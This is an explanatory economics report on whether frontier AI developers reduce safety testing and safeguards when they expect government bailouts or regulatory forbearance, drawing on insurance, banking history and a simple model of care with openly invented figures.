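# Moral hazard in AI developers' safety decisions when they expect state protection

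## Moral hazard and the forms of state protection

Moral hazard is the tendency of people and firms to take less care when they expect someone else to bear part of the loss. Economists first studied it in insurance and later applied the idea to banks, which have less reason to refuse risky loans if they expect a government rescue. A similar concern now applies to the companies that build the most capable AI models. If such a company expects the state to save it from collapse, or to avoid punishing or restricting it, the company may test its models for less time, release them sooner or spend less on safeguards than it otherwise would.

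### A house fire and a bank run

Fire insurance is the textbook example. Suppose a homeowner can buy a $500 alarm that would cut her expected fire losses by $800 (the figures are invented). Without insurance, she buys it. With a policy that covers nine-tenths of any loss, the alarm would save her only $80, so she doesn't buy it, and the insurer's expected payouts are $720 higher than they would be with the alarm. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) explains that insured people under-invest in precautions because they bear the whole cost but receive only some of the benefit. The problem would disappear if a contract could list every precaution and the insurer could check each one. An insurer can ask for fire extinguishers, but it has no practical way to make a driver stay alert. Insurers therefore leave some of the loss with the customer, for instance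 through a deductible, the initial part of any loss that the customer must pay.

The best-known case in banking is Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that was one of the largest in the United States. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* (2023) describes how it grew fast in the late 1970s by lending to oil and gas companies, and how it bought many such loans from Penn Square, a careless Oklahoma bank. An employee warned in an internal memo that problems in those loans could be going unnoticed, but her superiors largely ignored her. Penn Square failed in 1982. In May 1984 Continental's large depositors and other lenders panicked, and the bank lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days.

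Federal regulators feared that if Continental collapsed, other banks would follow, because at least 180 had substantial money at stake in it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, guaranteed all of Continental's creditors and lent it $2 billion. Later that summer the FDIC took 80 percent ownership of the bank's holding company. The shareholders lost their investment and the managers lost their jobs, but the creditors were safe. Critics objected that a policy of never letting large banks fail would invite those banks to take more risk, keep the profits and rely on the state to cover the losses.

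### Recklessness and weak rules are different problems

Continental's oil loans were a bad gamble, but they were a case of moral hazard only if its managers would have lent differently without the prospect of a rescue. Federal Reserve History traces the crisis to the bank's strategy of rapid growth and to the failure of internal controls and supervisors to catch the danger. Critics argued that other large banks and their lenders, having seen the rescue, might take risks they would otherwise have refused.

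The same care is needed with AI companies, which have many reasons to take risks even without state protection. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several. Founders of technology start-ups tend to be optimistic and overconfident, and venture capital rewards high-risk bets with very fast growth. There is also a version of the winner's curse, in which the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, and a founder who thinks an accident is impossible will not consider who would pay for it.

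Weak regulation is also distinct from moral hazard. A factory that pollutes a river upstream of a city harms people with whom it has no contract, and if no law makes it pay, it will pollute too much. Economists call such a harm an externality. Parra and Winter distinguish moral hazard by the contractual relationship between the person who decides and the party who bears the cost, such as a homeowner and her insurer. An AI developer that endangers strangers because no rule stops it is creating an externality, as the factory does. Moral hazard arises only if the developer also expects the state to step in on its behalf and takes more risk because of that expectation.

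No developer holds a written policy of this kind, so "contract" has to be read broadly. Parra and Winter concede that the boundary is tenuous, since one can read law and social norms as a contract among everyone in a society. Trout similarly treats the state as society's insurer of last resort under an implicit social contract, for which it often neglects to charge. This broad reading seems reasonable for AI, provided there is a strict test of whether the developer would behave more carefully if the expected protection were removed and nothing else changed.

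### From insurance to "too big to fail"

The term "moral hazard" came into frequent use in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, as private and public insurance spread in Europe and the United States. Some insurers may have meant it as an accusation, but the economists who adopted it did not. Kenneth Arrow began the economic analysis in 1963, when he asked why markets did not offer complete insurance against medical costs. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, describes Mark Pauly's 1968 reply. Pauly pointed out that people use more medical care once insurance lowers its price to them, so complete coverage may not be the best arrangement even for people who dislike risk. He wrote that this behaviour was a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". Arrow accepted the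 point in an answer that appeared directly after Pauly's comment.

Pauly's patients spend more after they fall ill, which economists call *ex post* moral hazard. The homeowner who skips the alarm shows *ex ante* moral hazard, which means taking less care before anything has gone wrong. Debate about AI developers mostly concerns *ex ante* moral hazard. In the 1970s economists generalised both kinds into a theory of contracts in which one party cannot fully observe what the other does. The idea then spread to employment, legal services and many other areas.

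Banking stretched the concept of moral hazard further. The Cleveland Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, defines the too-big-to-fail problem as regulators' unwillingness to close a large troubled bank because they believe the short-term costs are too high. Regulators had rescued banks on such grounds before 1984, but the phrase caught on after a congressional hearing on Continental, where Congressman Stewart McKinney remarked sourly that the country now had "a new kind of bank". Banks and their lenders have no policy document and pay no premium for this protection, so they infer their cover from what the state did last time.

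An **implicit guarantee** is protection that no law promises but that firms or investors expect. Marshall, Pellerin and Walter (2015), in *Bailout Barometer FAQs*, contrast it with explicit guarantees, such as deposit insurance, which are official policy. They estimate its extent by asking what market participants might reasonably expect from the government, given its past actions. Lacker and Weinberg (2010), in *Now How Large Is the Safety Net?*, report that implicit guarantees grew from 18 percent of US financial firms' liabilities in 1999 to 36 percent at the end of 2008, overtaking explicit guarantees, which fell from 27 to 22 percent. These estimates depend on researchers' judgement of what counts as a signal of support, and they include only firms that the government had protected through its statements or actions.

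Implicit guarantees matter partly because they weaken **market discipline**, the pressure that investors, lenders, partners or customers exert when they withdraw or charge more as a firm takes risk. The largest bank depositors lack full insurance because regulators presume that these depositors can judge a bank and will leave a dangerous one. Jeffrey Lacker, then president of the Richmond Fed, argues in *Creating the Richmond Fed's Bailout Barometer* (2015) that protected creditors have little reason to worry about what a financial firm does with their money, and so supply too much of it to risky activities. A guarantee can therefore raise risk even when, as at Continental, the owners and managers lose everything.

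Research on natural disasters uses the term **charity hazard** for moral hazard that arises from government relief for which the beneficiary has not paid. Raschky and Weck-Hannemann (2007), in *Charity Hazard*, call such relief a "premium-free insurance". After the floods of 2002, the Austrian government paid its citizens around €500 million, and German governments provided about the same amount in emergency relief. A household that expects such relief has less reason to buy flood insurance or protect its cellar. In some European countries without compulsory cover, only about 10 percent of people held private flood insurance, though Raschky and Weck-Hannemann also list other explanations, including high premiums, the effort of finding a policy and the common belief that a disaster will happen to somebody else.

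The flood example differs from the AI case because a flooded household receives relief for its own loss. Most of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people other than the developer, so relief paid to them would help the developer only if it replaced money the developer would otherwise have had to pay.

### What state protection can look like

State protection comes in two kinds. A **bailout** is state money, guarantees, contracts or relief that keep a firm or its investors from bearing a loss. **Forbearance** is a state's choice not to impose or enforce rules, penalties or restrictions when it could. The table sorts the main forms an AI developer might hope for.

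| Form | What the state does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and guarantees | Lends to a developer in trouble, or promises to repay its lenders | Bailout |
| State equity | Buys shares so that the company can keep operating | Bailout |
| Emergency contracts | Buys services on terms generous enough to carry the company through a crisis | Bailout |
| Relief and clean-up | Compensates victims or contains the damage, and does not recover the cost | Bailout |
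| Liability limits | Caps what victims may claim, or pays their claims itself | Forbearance if it only caps claims, bailout if it pays them |
| Unenforced rules | Declines to fine the developer, suspend its work or withdraw its model | Forbearance |

A government contract is a bailout only if it absorbs a company's loss, so a ministry that buys AI services at the market price has not bailed anyone out. Liability limits may or may not be bailouts. A law that only caps damages leaves victims to bear the remaining losses, but under the Price-Anderson Act the US government for a time indemnified operators of nuclear power plants, which amounts to a bailout arranged in advance.

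Emergency help is the easiest form of state protection to overlook. Trout points out that a company shifts costs to the public whenever the government contains an accident or supports its victims, even if the company never comes near insolvency. He takes a brief look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and finds that government charity was quite limited, but the companies responsible did rely on public emergency services and funds, even if the government eventually got its money back. If a company repays everything, most of the subsidy disappears.

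Bailout and forbearance also differ in timing and visibility. Most bailouts follow a loss, cost the treasury money and leave a record, as the rescue of Continental did. Forbearance can begin years before any accident, costs the treasury nothing at the time, and may leave no record, as when a regulator decides not to open an investigation. Forbearance also overlaps with under-regulation, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. The difference lies in what the developer expects. A country that has no rule on testing because its legislature never wrote one is under-regulated. A developer is counting on forbearance when the country has such a rule, or could readily make one, and the developer cuts its testing because it thinks itself too important for the state to restrain.

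### Frontier developers and the decisions they make

A **frontier developer** is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing computer programs and holding long conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier developers, and Chinese ones include DeepSeek.

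Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a large and profitable company that can fund research from its other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic grew with money from venture investors and from bigger technology companies that also supply them with computing power (Microsoft for OpenAI, Amazon and Google for Anthropic). None of the three is financed much like a bank. Continental relied on short-term borrowing that lenders could withdraw within days, and the guarantee worked by calming those lenders. A company that relies on selling shares has no depositors to calm. Protection might instead reassure its shareholders, its partners or the lenders who finance its data centres, so a mechanism found in banks may not work the same way for AI developers.

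A developer makes safety decisions when it chooses how long to test a model before release, what to test it for, and whether and to whom to release it. It also decides whether to pause work if a model behaves dangerously during training, and how much to spend on safeguards, such as research on making models reliable or systems that watch for misuse. **Care** here means everything a developer gives up in these decisions to lower the chance of harm, whether money, computing power, time, or the release itself. Outsiders see only part of this care. A regulator can confirm that a company ran a test but can hardly tell how hard the testers looked for trouble.

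The most important harms here are **tail risks**, the risks of rare but very large losses. Trout's examples are a criminal using AI to help make a biological or chemical weapon, and AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) disabling critical infrastructure or causing mass casualties. State help is most plausible for tail risks, since a small accident would not threaten a large developer or move a government to act. Tail risks also receive the least care, even before any expectation of state help. Trout notes that people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and that managers show the same bias.

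### The question

The question is whether a frontier developer that expects a bailout or forbearance takes less care over tail risks than it would if it expected no protection but the law, its competitors, its finances and its own view of the danger were the same.

That comparison depends on what developers and their backers believe, so whether a government should or would rescue a developer matters here only insofar as it affects those beliefs. A developer that wrongly expects a rescue may cut its testing just as one that rightly expects it would. A rescue that nobody foresaw cannot have influenced earlier decisions, though it will shape what other companies expect afterwards.

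Trout sets two conditions for charity hazard to take hold in the industry. AI must be able to cause a catastrophe large enough to force an emergency response from the government, and the industry must seem critical enough to the economy or to national security that the government would prop it up. He considers the first condition met until more of the catastrophes that experts warn about can be ruled out, and thinks the second becomes more likely to be met over time. But he adds that the more one expects a disaster to bring a regulatory backlash, the less one should expect it to bring a bailout.

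## Three views of what expected protection does

Writers on AI policy disagree about whether the prospect of state help makes developers less careful. Some think it does, for much the same reasons that a guarantee can make a bank reckless. Others reject the comparison with banks because they think a developer has little chance of a rescue and little to gain from one. A third group agrees that developers neglect safety but blames causes that would remain even if developers expected no protection. Most of these writers were discussing investment bubbles, insurance or liability law, so applying their arguments to safety decisions, such as how long to test a model, takes some extra reasoning.

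### Protection dulls care

A government that wants AI developers to be careful has good reason to announce that it will never rescue one. Once a disaster has happened, though, the announcement can no longer make anyone careful, and the government must choose between paying and letting an important industry collapse. It will often pay, so a developer that foresees this can ignore the announcement. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that a government cannot credibly promise to withhold a bailout from a critical sector or relief from the victims of a major disaster, so it always bears some of the risk.

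Trout's later study of AI insurance builds on this. It gives two conditions for charity hazard, a large enough catastrophe and an industry that seems too critical to abandon. The second depends on what officials believe, so an industry could meet it without being indispensable. Trout observes that US administrations of both parties have increasingly treated AI as critical to national security and the economy, and that many commentators attribute this to the industry's lobbying. If they are right, AI developers, unlike a homeowner dealing with her insurer, can help create the protection they hope for.

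Trout's definition of charity also includes favourable loans and contracts that help a critical industry recover faster. The argument therefore extends to a company like Google DeepMind, whose parent could survive a very large bill but would still gain if the state paid part of it.

Trout takes his evidence from other industries. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the US government covers part of insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. It charges them only after an attack and at roughly flat rates, so insurers that take on more risk don't pay more for their cover. Trout cites comparisons with similar programmes in other developed countries as evidence of moral hazard among these insurers. He also reports that concern about charity hazard led the US government to phase out its indemnities for nuclear operators and make the operators share more of the risk among themselves.

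US flood insurance fits the pattern less well. The government has struggled to price it properly, which ought to encourage carelessness, but people who buy more cover against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, apparently because cautious people do both. This is more reassuring about households than about companies whose founders, by Trout's own account, tend to be overconfident.

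The *International AI Safety Report* raises a similar worry, based on customers' dependence on developers. Training a leading model costs so much that small companies often seek a merger or partnership with a large one, and trade access to their inventions for computing power. Hospitals, banks and other critical services could come to depend on a few suppliers. A government would then be reluctant to let one of them fail, and the supplier, knowing this, might take excessive risks or cut corners on safety. The report adds that the empirical evidence for this effect, which comes from other industries, is mixed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises the same concern and suggests that society could place heavier obligations on AI companies as their systemic importance grows.

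The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, makes the argument more bluntly in its 2026 report *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. It warns that a bailout would lead companies to expect the government to rescue them if they grow big enough. One of its examples is Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. Nearly 90 percent of the bank's deposits were above the $250,000 that federal insurance covers, and many belonged to venture capitalists and technology founders. Some of them spent a weekend warning officials that the whole technology industry was at risk. Regulators then guaranteed every deposit, and the Institute puts the resulting public loss at about $20 billion. Technology investors who remember that rescue have reason to expect others, even if they have never studied Continental Illinois.

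The Institute, however, is writing about reckless borrowing. A company that borrows too much because it expects a rescue may still test its models enough, and it might even spend some of the borrowed money on safety. The argument extends to safety only if the expected help would also cover the cost of an accident or come with lenient treatment from regulators.

### The value of seeming too big to fail

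A developer could benefit from looking too big to fail even if no bailout ever came. Anton Leicht makes this case about OpenAI in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, written in late 2025, a few weeks after the company's finance chief floated a federal "backstop" and its chief executive backed away from the idea. Leicht doubts that a bailout was ever OpenAI's main aim, since a company that needed one might never regain the trust of the public or its investors. He argues that looking too big to fail is useful in the meantime in two ways.

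One use of expected protection is political. AI developers depend on favourable treatment from government on matters such as data use, lawsuits, energy supply and permits for data centres, but AI is unpopular with voters. A politician thinking of withdrawing that support has to consider whether this could cause a stock market crash or ruin companies that have deals with the developer. The bigger the developer looks, the more damage withdrawal seems likely to do. The other use is commercial. Data centres are risky ventures, and an investor who fears a bubble will be more willing to sign a deal if the state seems likely to step in.

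Leicht attributes the impression to AI's role in a rising stock market, OpenAI's many deals with companies and foreign governments, and the growing belief that AI is a basic economic and strategic resource. Each deal gives someone else a reason to plead for OpenAI's survival. He considers the strategic argument largely sound and supports public help for AI as a whole, but he objects to a single company using that argument to gain an advantage over its competitors.

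The political benefit Leicht describes is close to forbearance, so it bears on safety testing, although he does not discuss that subject. An official who fears the consequences of withdrawing support from a developer has a similar reason to hesitate before suspending its model or fining it heavily. A developer that knows this has less reason to take care, even while it is solvent. The commercial benefit has a more ambiguous effect on safety. Cheaper funding may weaken market discipline, but it also relieves some of the financial pressure that leads companies to rush.

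His argument also explains why the impression of a backstop works best when nobody states it. After OpenAI's finance chief spoke of a backstop, the White House denied planning a bailout, and critics began to treat unrelated OpenAI proposals as attempts to get one. Leicht thinks this destroyed a helpful ambiguity and made a real bailout less likely. Public denials may therefore do some good by making investors less sure of a bailout, even if a government could not keep to them in a crisis.

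### Developers are not banks

Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, rejects the comparison outright in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (2025). He argues that nothing in the technology industry is too big to fail, and that failure is part of how Silicon Valley works. He sees a technology company as a group of talented people with a common goal. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, almost all the staff said they would leave for Microsoft. Albergotti expects that if OpenAI failed, its people would move to other companies and do useful work there.

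David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", made a similar point when he ruled out a bailout in November 2025. He wrote that the United States had at least five major frontier developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. A developer that believed him would have no reason to take risks in the hope of being rescued.

Although the Open Markets Institute fears bailouts, it supplies much of the supporting detail. A bank's failure can freeze the money people need for wages and bills, and the damage can spread to other banks that may hold claims on it. AI companies do not hold household deposits, and they can go through ordinary bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. They also employ few people. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 workers in early 2026, compared with about 242,000 at General Motors in 2008, the year before its main rescue. The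 Institute also argues that generative AI has little strategic value, but moral hazard depends on whether officials agree, and many do not.

Leicht also thinks a bailout is unlikely. He argues that governments rescue companies for their political importance, as they did with Lockheed in 1971 for its role in defence and the carmakers in 2008–09 for their jobs. OpenAI could make a claim like Lockheed's, but a crash would weaken that claim because people would ask why such an important technology had failed to earn what its makers had promised. Other firms could take over the data centres and chips more easily than anyone can convert a car factory. Bailing out an unpopular industry could also lose a president votes.

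Yet Leicht does not accept Sacks's argument that developers are replaceable. He doubts the rest of the industry could survive if OpenAI failed, because the company is so closely identified with AI and has signed so many deals. Albergotti himself prints a counter-argument from the journalist Shakeel Hashim that public money is the natural outcome if politicians really think the race with China is existential. Sacks later gave this worry some support. The Open Markets Institute quotes him as writing, within weeks of his denial, that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession.

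Sacks's two statements are consistent if the government would protect the industry but not any particular company. Suppose one developer causes a catastrophe, and the state lets it go bankrupt while lending money to its rivals. That developer gains nothing from the rescue, so expecting one gives it no reason to be careless. Protection for the whole industry would make a developer less careful only if it could expect a share of the help after causing harm, or if the state could not do without that developer in particular.

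A company's owners and managers may lose everything even if it is rescued, as they did at Continental Illinois. If AI developers expect the same, the prospect of rescue should not tempt the people who decide when to release a model to take more risks, although it may still reassure the developers' lenders. But managers do not always lose so much. The Open Markets Institute notes that the head of General Motors left in March 2009 with a $20 million severance package, after the company had accepted more than $17 billion in public money. The insurer AIG paid more than $165 million in retention bonuses within months of its rescue.

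The effect of expected protection also depends on the kind of harm, because a bailout can tempt a company only by restoring what it would lose, and no payment can undo mass death. Trout (2024) notes that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, meaning that they could not pay for the damage. A developer's managers would be among the victims of the very worst outcomes, so they cannot sensibly count on the state to compensate them. This reasoning has much less force for a disaster such as a long power failure, which would be terrible but which a company and a state could both survive.

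A developer also needs the trust of its customers and the public, which it could lose without going bankrupt. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that releasing risky models may damage a company's reputation, which could give it more reason to invest in safety than short-term competition would suggest. State money might replace lost revenue for a time, but it could not restore customers' trust in the product. Trout acknowledges that public anger might also lead to strict regulation instead of a bailout.

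Albergotti and Sacks were discussing commercial failure, so neither shows that developers will be careful about catastrophes. They do give a reason to doubt one cause of carelessness. Their argument is strong for a bailout after an ordinary bankruptcy, but it is weaker for a crisis that hits several developers at once, and it barely applies to forbearance.

### Causes that would remain without protection

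In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, gives reasons to expect that developers would neglect safety even if they were certain that the state would never help them. Friedman starts from the fact that no company can pay for a large enough disaster. A person or company is **judgment-proof** if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, and the part it could not pay does not deter it. Friedman mentions estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and suggests that an AI system might help someone release a worse virus. A company with $100 billion could lose no more than that, whether it caused $100 billion of damage or $16 trillion.

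Competition makes the problem worse. The first company to sell a much more capable model may win customers, capital and even geopolitical influence, so a developer may fall behind if it moves money and computing power from new capabilities to safety. Each company may cut corners even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, who said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised that it would happen with or without him. Regulators know less than the companies and move more slowly, so a rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

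Friedman describes judgment-proofness as moral hazard under a different name, because the company takes more risk when its victims bear part of the loss. It has the same structure as moral hazard from expected bailouts, but the two should be kept separate because a bankrupt company escapes the debts it cannot pay even if the state does nothing. A government could therefore rule out all bailouts and leave judgment-proofness unchanged. Friedman would address it by making the other developers pay what the bankrupt one could not.

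Although Trout warns of charity hazard, his own list of causes supports this line of argument. He cites the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the economics of safety research. A developer pays for this research in advance, but competitors can often copy the results, so each developer has an incentive to let others do the work. Reputation creates a similar problem. If one company's accident would turn the public against the whole industry, a careless company puts its rivals' reputations at risk along with its own but bears only part of the damage.

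Good intentions would not remove all these dangers. Trout borrows the idea of the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several well-meaning people can each take a risky step on their own judgement. For example, ten developers who all want to benefit humanity might each assess whether a powerful model is safe. If one wrongly concludes that it is and releases it, the caution of the other nine doesn't help. This danger grows with the number of developers and doesn't depend on any of them expecting a bailout.

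Trout had expected judgment-proofness to be the main problem and was surprised to conclude otherwise. He asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. He says his gut feeling is that their chief executives would not behave much differently. A sceptic could similarly ask whether the same executives would slow down if Congress outlawed bailouts tomorrow. Trout first lists the distortions he considers most important in the AI industry as the race, the underfunding of safety research, shared reputation and overconfidence. He leaves charity hazard out of that list and discusses it later.

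The *International AI Safety Report* argues that companies with high fixed costs and strong competition tend to underinvest in safety, and cites early airlines that sometimes cut corners because their profit margins were small. But it acknowledges that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking. So although the race between developers affects them more obviously than the hope of a bailout does, researchers have not measured how either affects how careful they are.

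Friedman also questions Albergotti's optimism about letting developers fail. He notes that a bankrupt developer might have been close to a breakthrough in safety, and that its staff and assets might pass to less scrupulous companies or to foreign competitors. He concludes that it may sometimes be better to keep such a company in business. Officials who agreed would have a safety argument for a bailout as well as an economic one. Developers could then expect help because they held dangerous technology, which would worsen the moral hazard that Friedman wants to contain.

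### How the views fit together

Someone can combine these positions by believing that no government will bail out a failed developer, that competition causes most of the neglect of safety, and also that developers take less care because they expect lenient regulators.

A developer with strong rivals and impatient investors might expect that if it went bankrupt, its shareholders would lose everything and its competitors would hire its engineers. In that case, Albergotti is right about bailouts, and Friedman is right that the race pushes the company to hurry. But the company might also believe that the government, anxious about China, would not delay the release of a leading American model over a disputed safety test. If it drops the test for that reason, the expectation of forbearance has made it less careful, even though it never expected public money.

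The main objections to the bank comparison do not apply when the protection a company expects is forbearance, meaning that regulators leave rules unenforced. Shareholders gain from forbearance from the start, because the company can sell its product sooner. The company collects this benefit before any catastrophe, so it makes no difference that a catastrophe would be irreparable. Politicians who would not dare to vote for a bailout may find it easy to leave a rule unenforced, because that attracts less attention. Replaceability offers some reassurance, because a government with five leading developers can restrain one and still rely on the other four. It offers less if officials think that restraining one would lead to restraining all of them, and so to losing to a foreign rival. The objection that companies fear losing customers still applies, whatever regulators do.

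The argument from other causes is partly that expected protection reduces safety work less than other pressures do. Suppose a developer with no competitors and no expected protection would test a new model for twelve weeks (the figures are invented). Competition cuts this to four weeks, and the expectation of lenient regulators cuts it to three. A government that removed the protection but not the competition would restore only one of the nine lost weeks, though that week is a quarter of the testing that competition had left. Now suppose that competition had already cut testing to a legal minimum of four weeks. A law-abiding company would not test for less time because it hoped for a bailout, but a company could do so if it believed that nobody would enforce the minimum.

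Competition and expected protection can also reinforce each other. A company in a race gains more from leniency than one with no rivals, and if all the competitors expect leniency, each must assume that the others will cut their testing too. It may then be impossible to divide the blame precisely between the two causes.

### What divides them

Several factual questions remain, and the answers could differ for bailouts and forbearance.

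| Question | Protection is a greater danger if | Protection is a lesser danger if |
|---|---|---|
| How does protection change a developer's incentives? | It lets the developer keep the gains from risk and pass on the losses | It makes the developer's future more valuable, and so worth more care |
| What did banks do when they had guarantees? | They took risks that similar banks without guarantees avoided | They behaved much like other banks |
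| What can developers expect? | Officials think them too important to lose or restrain | Officials would let them fail and would enforce the rules |
| Which harms could a bailout repair? | The disasters that developers have in mind are costly but survivable | The disasters they have in mind are irreversible |
| Do investors and strategic partners punish catastrophic risk? | They care mainly about growth, or count on the state | They withdraw or charge more when a developer is careless |
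| Do reputation and fear of a backlash keep developers careful? | The careless company can leave much of the damage to its rivals | An accident would ruin the company that caused it |
| How much do limited liability and competition already explain? | Developers take still less care when they expect protection | Developers take just as little care when they expect none |

Developers' conduct alone will not settle these questions. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems crossed certain danger thresholds. A company might do this because it expected forbearance, because it feared its rivals, or because it had come to think its old thresholds were misplaced. To identify moral hazard, a researcher would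 have to find a case in which only expected protection changed, and then see whether developers' care changed with it.

If it did, governments would face a practical problem, because they may want to support AI companies for other reasons or may have to help in an emergency. They could try to keep developers uncertain about whether help would come, or charge for protection in advance and reserve it for companies that meet safety conditions. Governments would have to keep to either policy in the situation Trout describes, when a disaster has already happened and refusing to help looks worse than a rescue.

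## How bailouts and forbearance change the incentive to take care

A small model can show how much an expected rescue or a lenient regulator might change a developer's choices, and when protection might make the developer more careful. All the dollar amounts and percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so the comparisons between cases matter more than any single figure.

### How much care a developer would choose

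*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out the standard economic model of accidents. Someone spends an amount *x* on care and has a probability *p*(*x*) of causing a harm *h*. More care lowers the probability, but each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A person who must pay for all the harm he causes bears this whole sum, so he chooses that level. If he expects to pay for only part of the harm, he spends less on care.

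To put numbers on this, suppose that care reduces the chance of a disaster according to the formula

*p* = *p*₀ · exp(−*x*/*k*)

Here *p*₀ is the chance of disaster if the developer takes no care, and *k* measures how expensive safety is. If *k* is $1 billion, every $690 million of care halves the remaining chance of disaster. Because care includes delay and unreleased models, only part of *x* appears in a safety budget. Suppose *p*₀ is 5 percent and the developer would lose *L* = $500 billion in a disaster.

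The first $690 million of care cuts the chance from 5 to 2.5 percent, which saves the developer $12.5 billion in expected losses. The next $690 million saves half as much, and so on. An extra dollar lowers the chance by *p*/*k*, which is worth *pL*/*k* to the developer. It stops when that dollar saves exactly one dollar, so the chance of disaster it accepts is

*p* = *k*/*L*

With these figures, the developer accepts a chance of 0.2 percent, or 1 in 500, and spends about $3.2 billion to reach it. The starting chance affects how much the developer has to spend but not the chance it accepts.

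Now suppose society as a whole would lose $5 trillion. By the same calculation, the socially best chance of that loss is 0.02 percent, which would require the developer to spend about $5.5 billion on care. The developer's $2.3 billion shortfall is due to an externality and would exist even without state protection. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, described the extreme case, in which developers could make trillions from AI that automates the economy, but nobody would hold them liable for the deaths if it led to human extinction. Moral hazard is any further shortfall caused by the expectation of state help.

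### Dividing the loss

Bailouts and forbearance protect different parts of *L*. Averaged over the disasters it can imagine, suppose the developer would lose *V* = $300 billion because it became insolvent and its owners lost the business. It would lose another *R* = $200 billion through penalties and restrictions, such as fines and suspended models. Let *b* be the share of *V* that it expects a bailout to restore, and *f* the share of *R* that it expects the state to waive. Then

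*L* = (1 − *b*)*V* + (1 − *f*)*R*

Both shares reflect how likely the help is and how generous it would be. For a developer that cares only about average outcomes, *b* is 0.5 whether it has an even chance of a complete rescue or is certain of a rescue that restores half the loss.

| What the developer expects | Its loss in a disaster | Chance of disaster it accepts | Spending on care |
|---|---|---|---|
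| No protection | $500bn | 0.20% | $3.22bn |
| A bailout that restores half of *V* | $350bn | 0.29% | $2.86bn |
| Forbearance that waives half of *R* | $400bn | 0.25% | $3.00bn |
| Both | $250bn | 0.40% | $2.53bn |

A developer that expects both kinds of protection saves about $690 million, roughly a fifth of its spending on care. The chance of disaster doubles, and society's expected loss rises by $10 billion. A modest cut in care can therefore add a lot to society's expected loss when a disaster would do great harm, mostly to other people.

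In this model, the proportional rise in the chance of disaster depends only on the share of the loss the state covers. If safety were twice as expensive, every percentage in the table would double, but protection that halved *L* would still double the chance of disaster. Once the state covers 96 percent of the loss, the developer has only $20 billion at stake, and even the first dollar spent on safety would reduce its expected loss by no more than a dollar. It therefore spends nothing, and the chance of disaster returns to 5 percent.

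The share *b* includes only what would reach the people whose interests guide the decision. Owners who expect to lose everything in a rescue, as Continental's did, have a *b* of zero even if the state repays every lender. In the model in *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking* (Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2016), a promise to bail out shareholders always makes a bank riskier, but a promise to protect its lenders can make it riskier or safer. Protected lenders accept lower interest, so the bank keeps more of the profit when its loans succeed and has more reason to check its borrowers. But those lenders also stop charging more when the bank takes more risk. If few of them were adjusting their terms to the bank's conduct anyway, the guarantee removes little discipline and can make the bank safer.

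Cordella and colleagues also find that a bank free to choose how much debt to take on borrows more when it expects a bailout, which clearly raises risk. Capital rules limit how much a real bank can borrow. AI developers face no equivalent rules, so the reassuring version of the result applies less easily to them.

*Let the Worst One Fail* (Philippon and Wang, 2021) assumes that a government cannot credibly threaten to withhold all help when several large banks are failing at once, but can still choose which banks get the money. All banks take too much risk if they receive the same support. Giving the better performers more than the worst makes each bank try to stay out of the bottom group, which can bring care back to the best level without changing the size of the bailout. A developer that caused a disaster could likewise expect nothing while its rivals received billions, so *b* also does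 not measure how much help the industry as a whole would get.

The threat of being left to fail is weaker when firms cannot easily replace one another, because the government then has a reason to rescue even a bad performer. In Philippon and Wang's worst case, one bank is so closely connected to the others that saving it is the cheapest way to save them all. That bank is fully insured and takes as much risk as it can. This is a formal version of the worry about a single AI developer on which many partners depend.

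Bianchi (2016), in *Efficient Bailouts?*, finds that broad support in a general crisis does limited harm to incentives, whereas bailouts targeted at individual firms leave the economy much more exposed to crises. This is compatible with the previous result on targeting, despite the apparent conflict, because the effect on incentives depends on whether a firm's own failure brings it more help. Targeted rescues reward failure when they go to whichever firm is in trouble, but not when they favour the best performers.

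### When protection makes a firm more careful

So far we have treated *V* as fixed, whatever the state promises. But protection can make a company worth more, which gives its owners more reason to avoid losing it. In *Bank Bailouts*, Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999) call this the **value effect**. They show that it can outweigh moral hazard when a central bank commits in advance to rescue banks only in certain circumstances, such as a severe shock to the whole economy. A bank cannot cause or prevent a recession, so protection against recessions does not reward careless lending, but it does make a well-run bank more likely to survive and collect its future profits.

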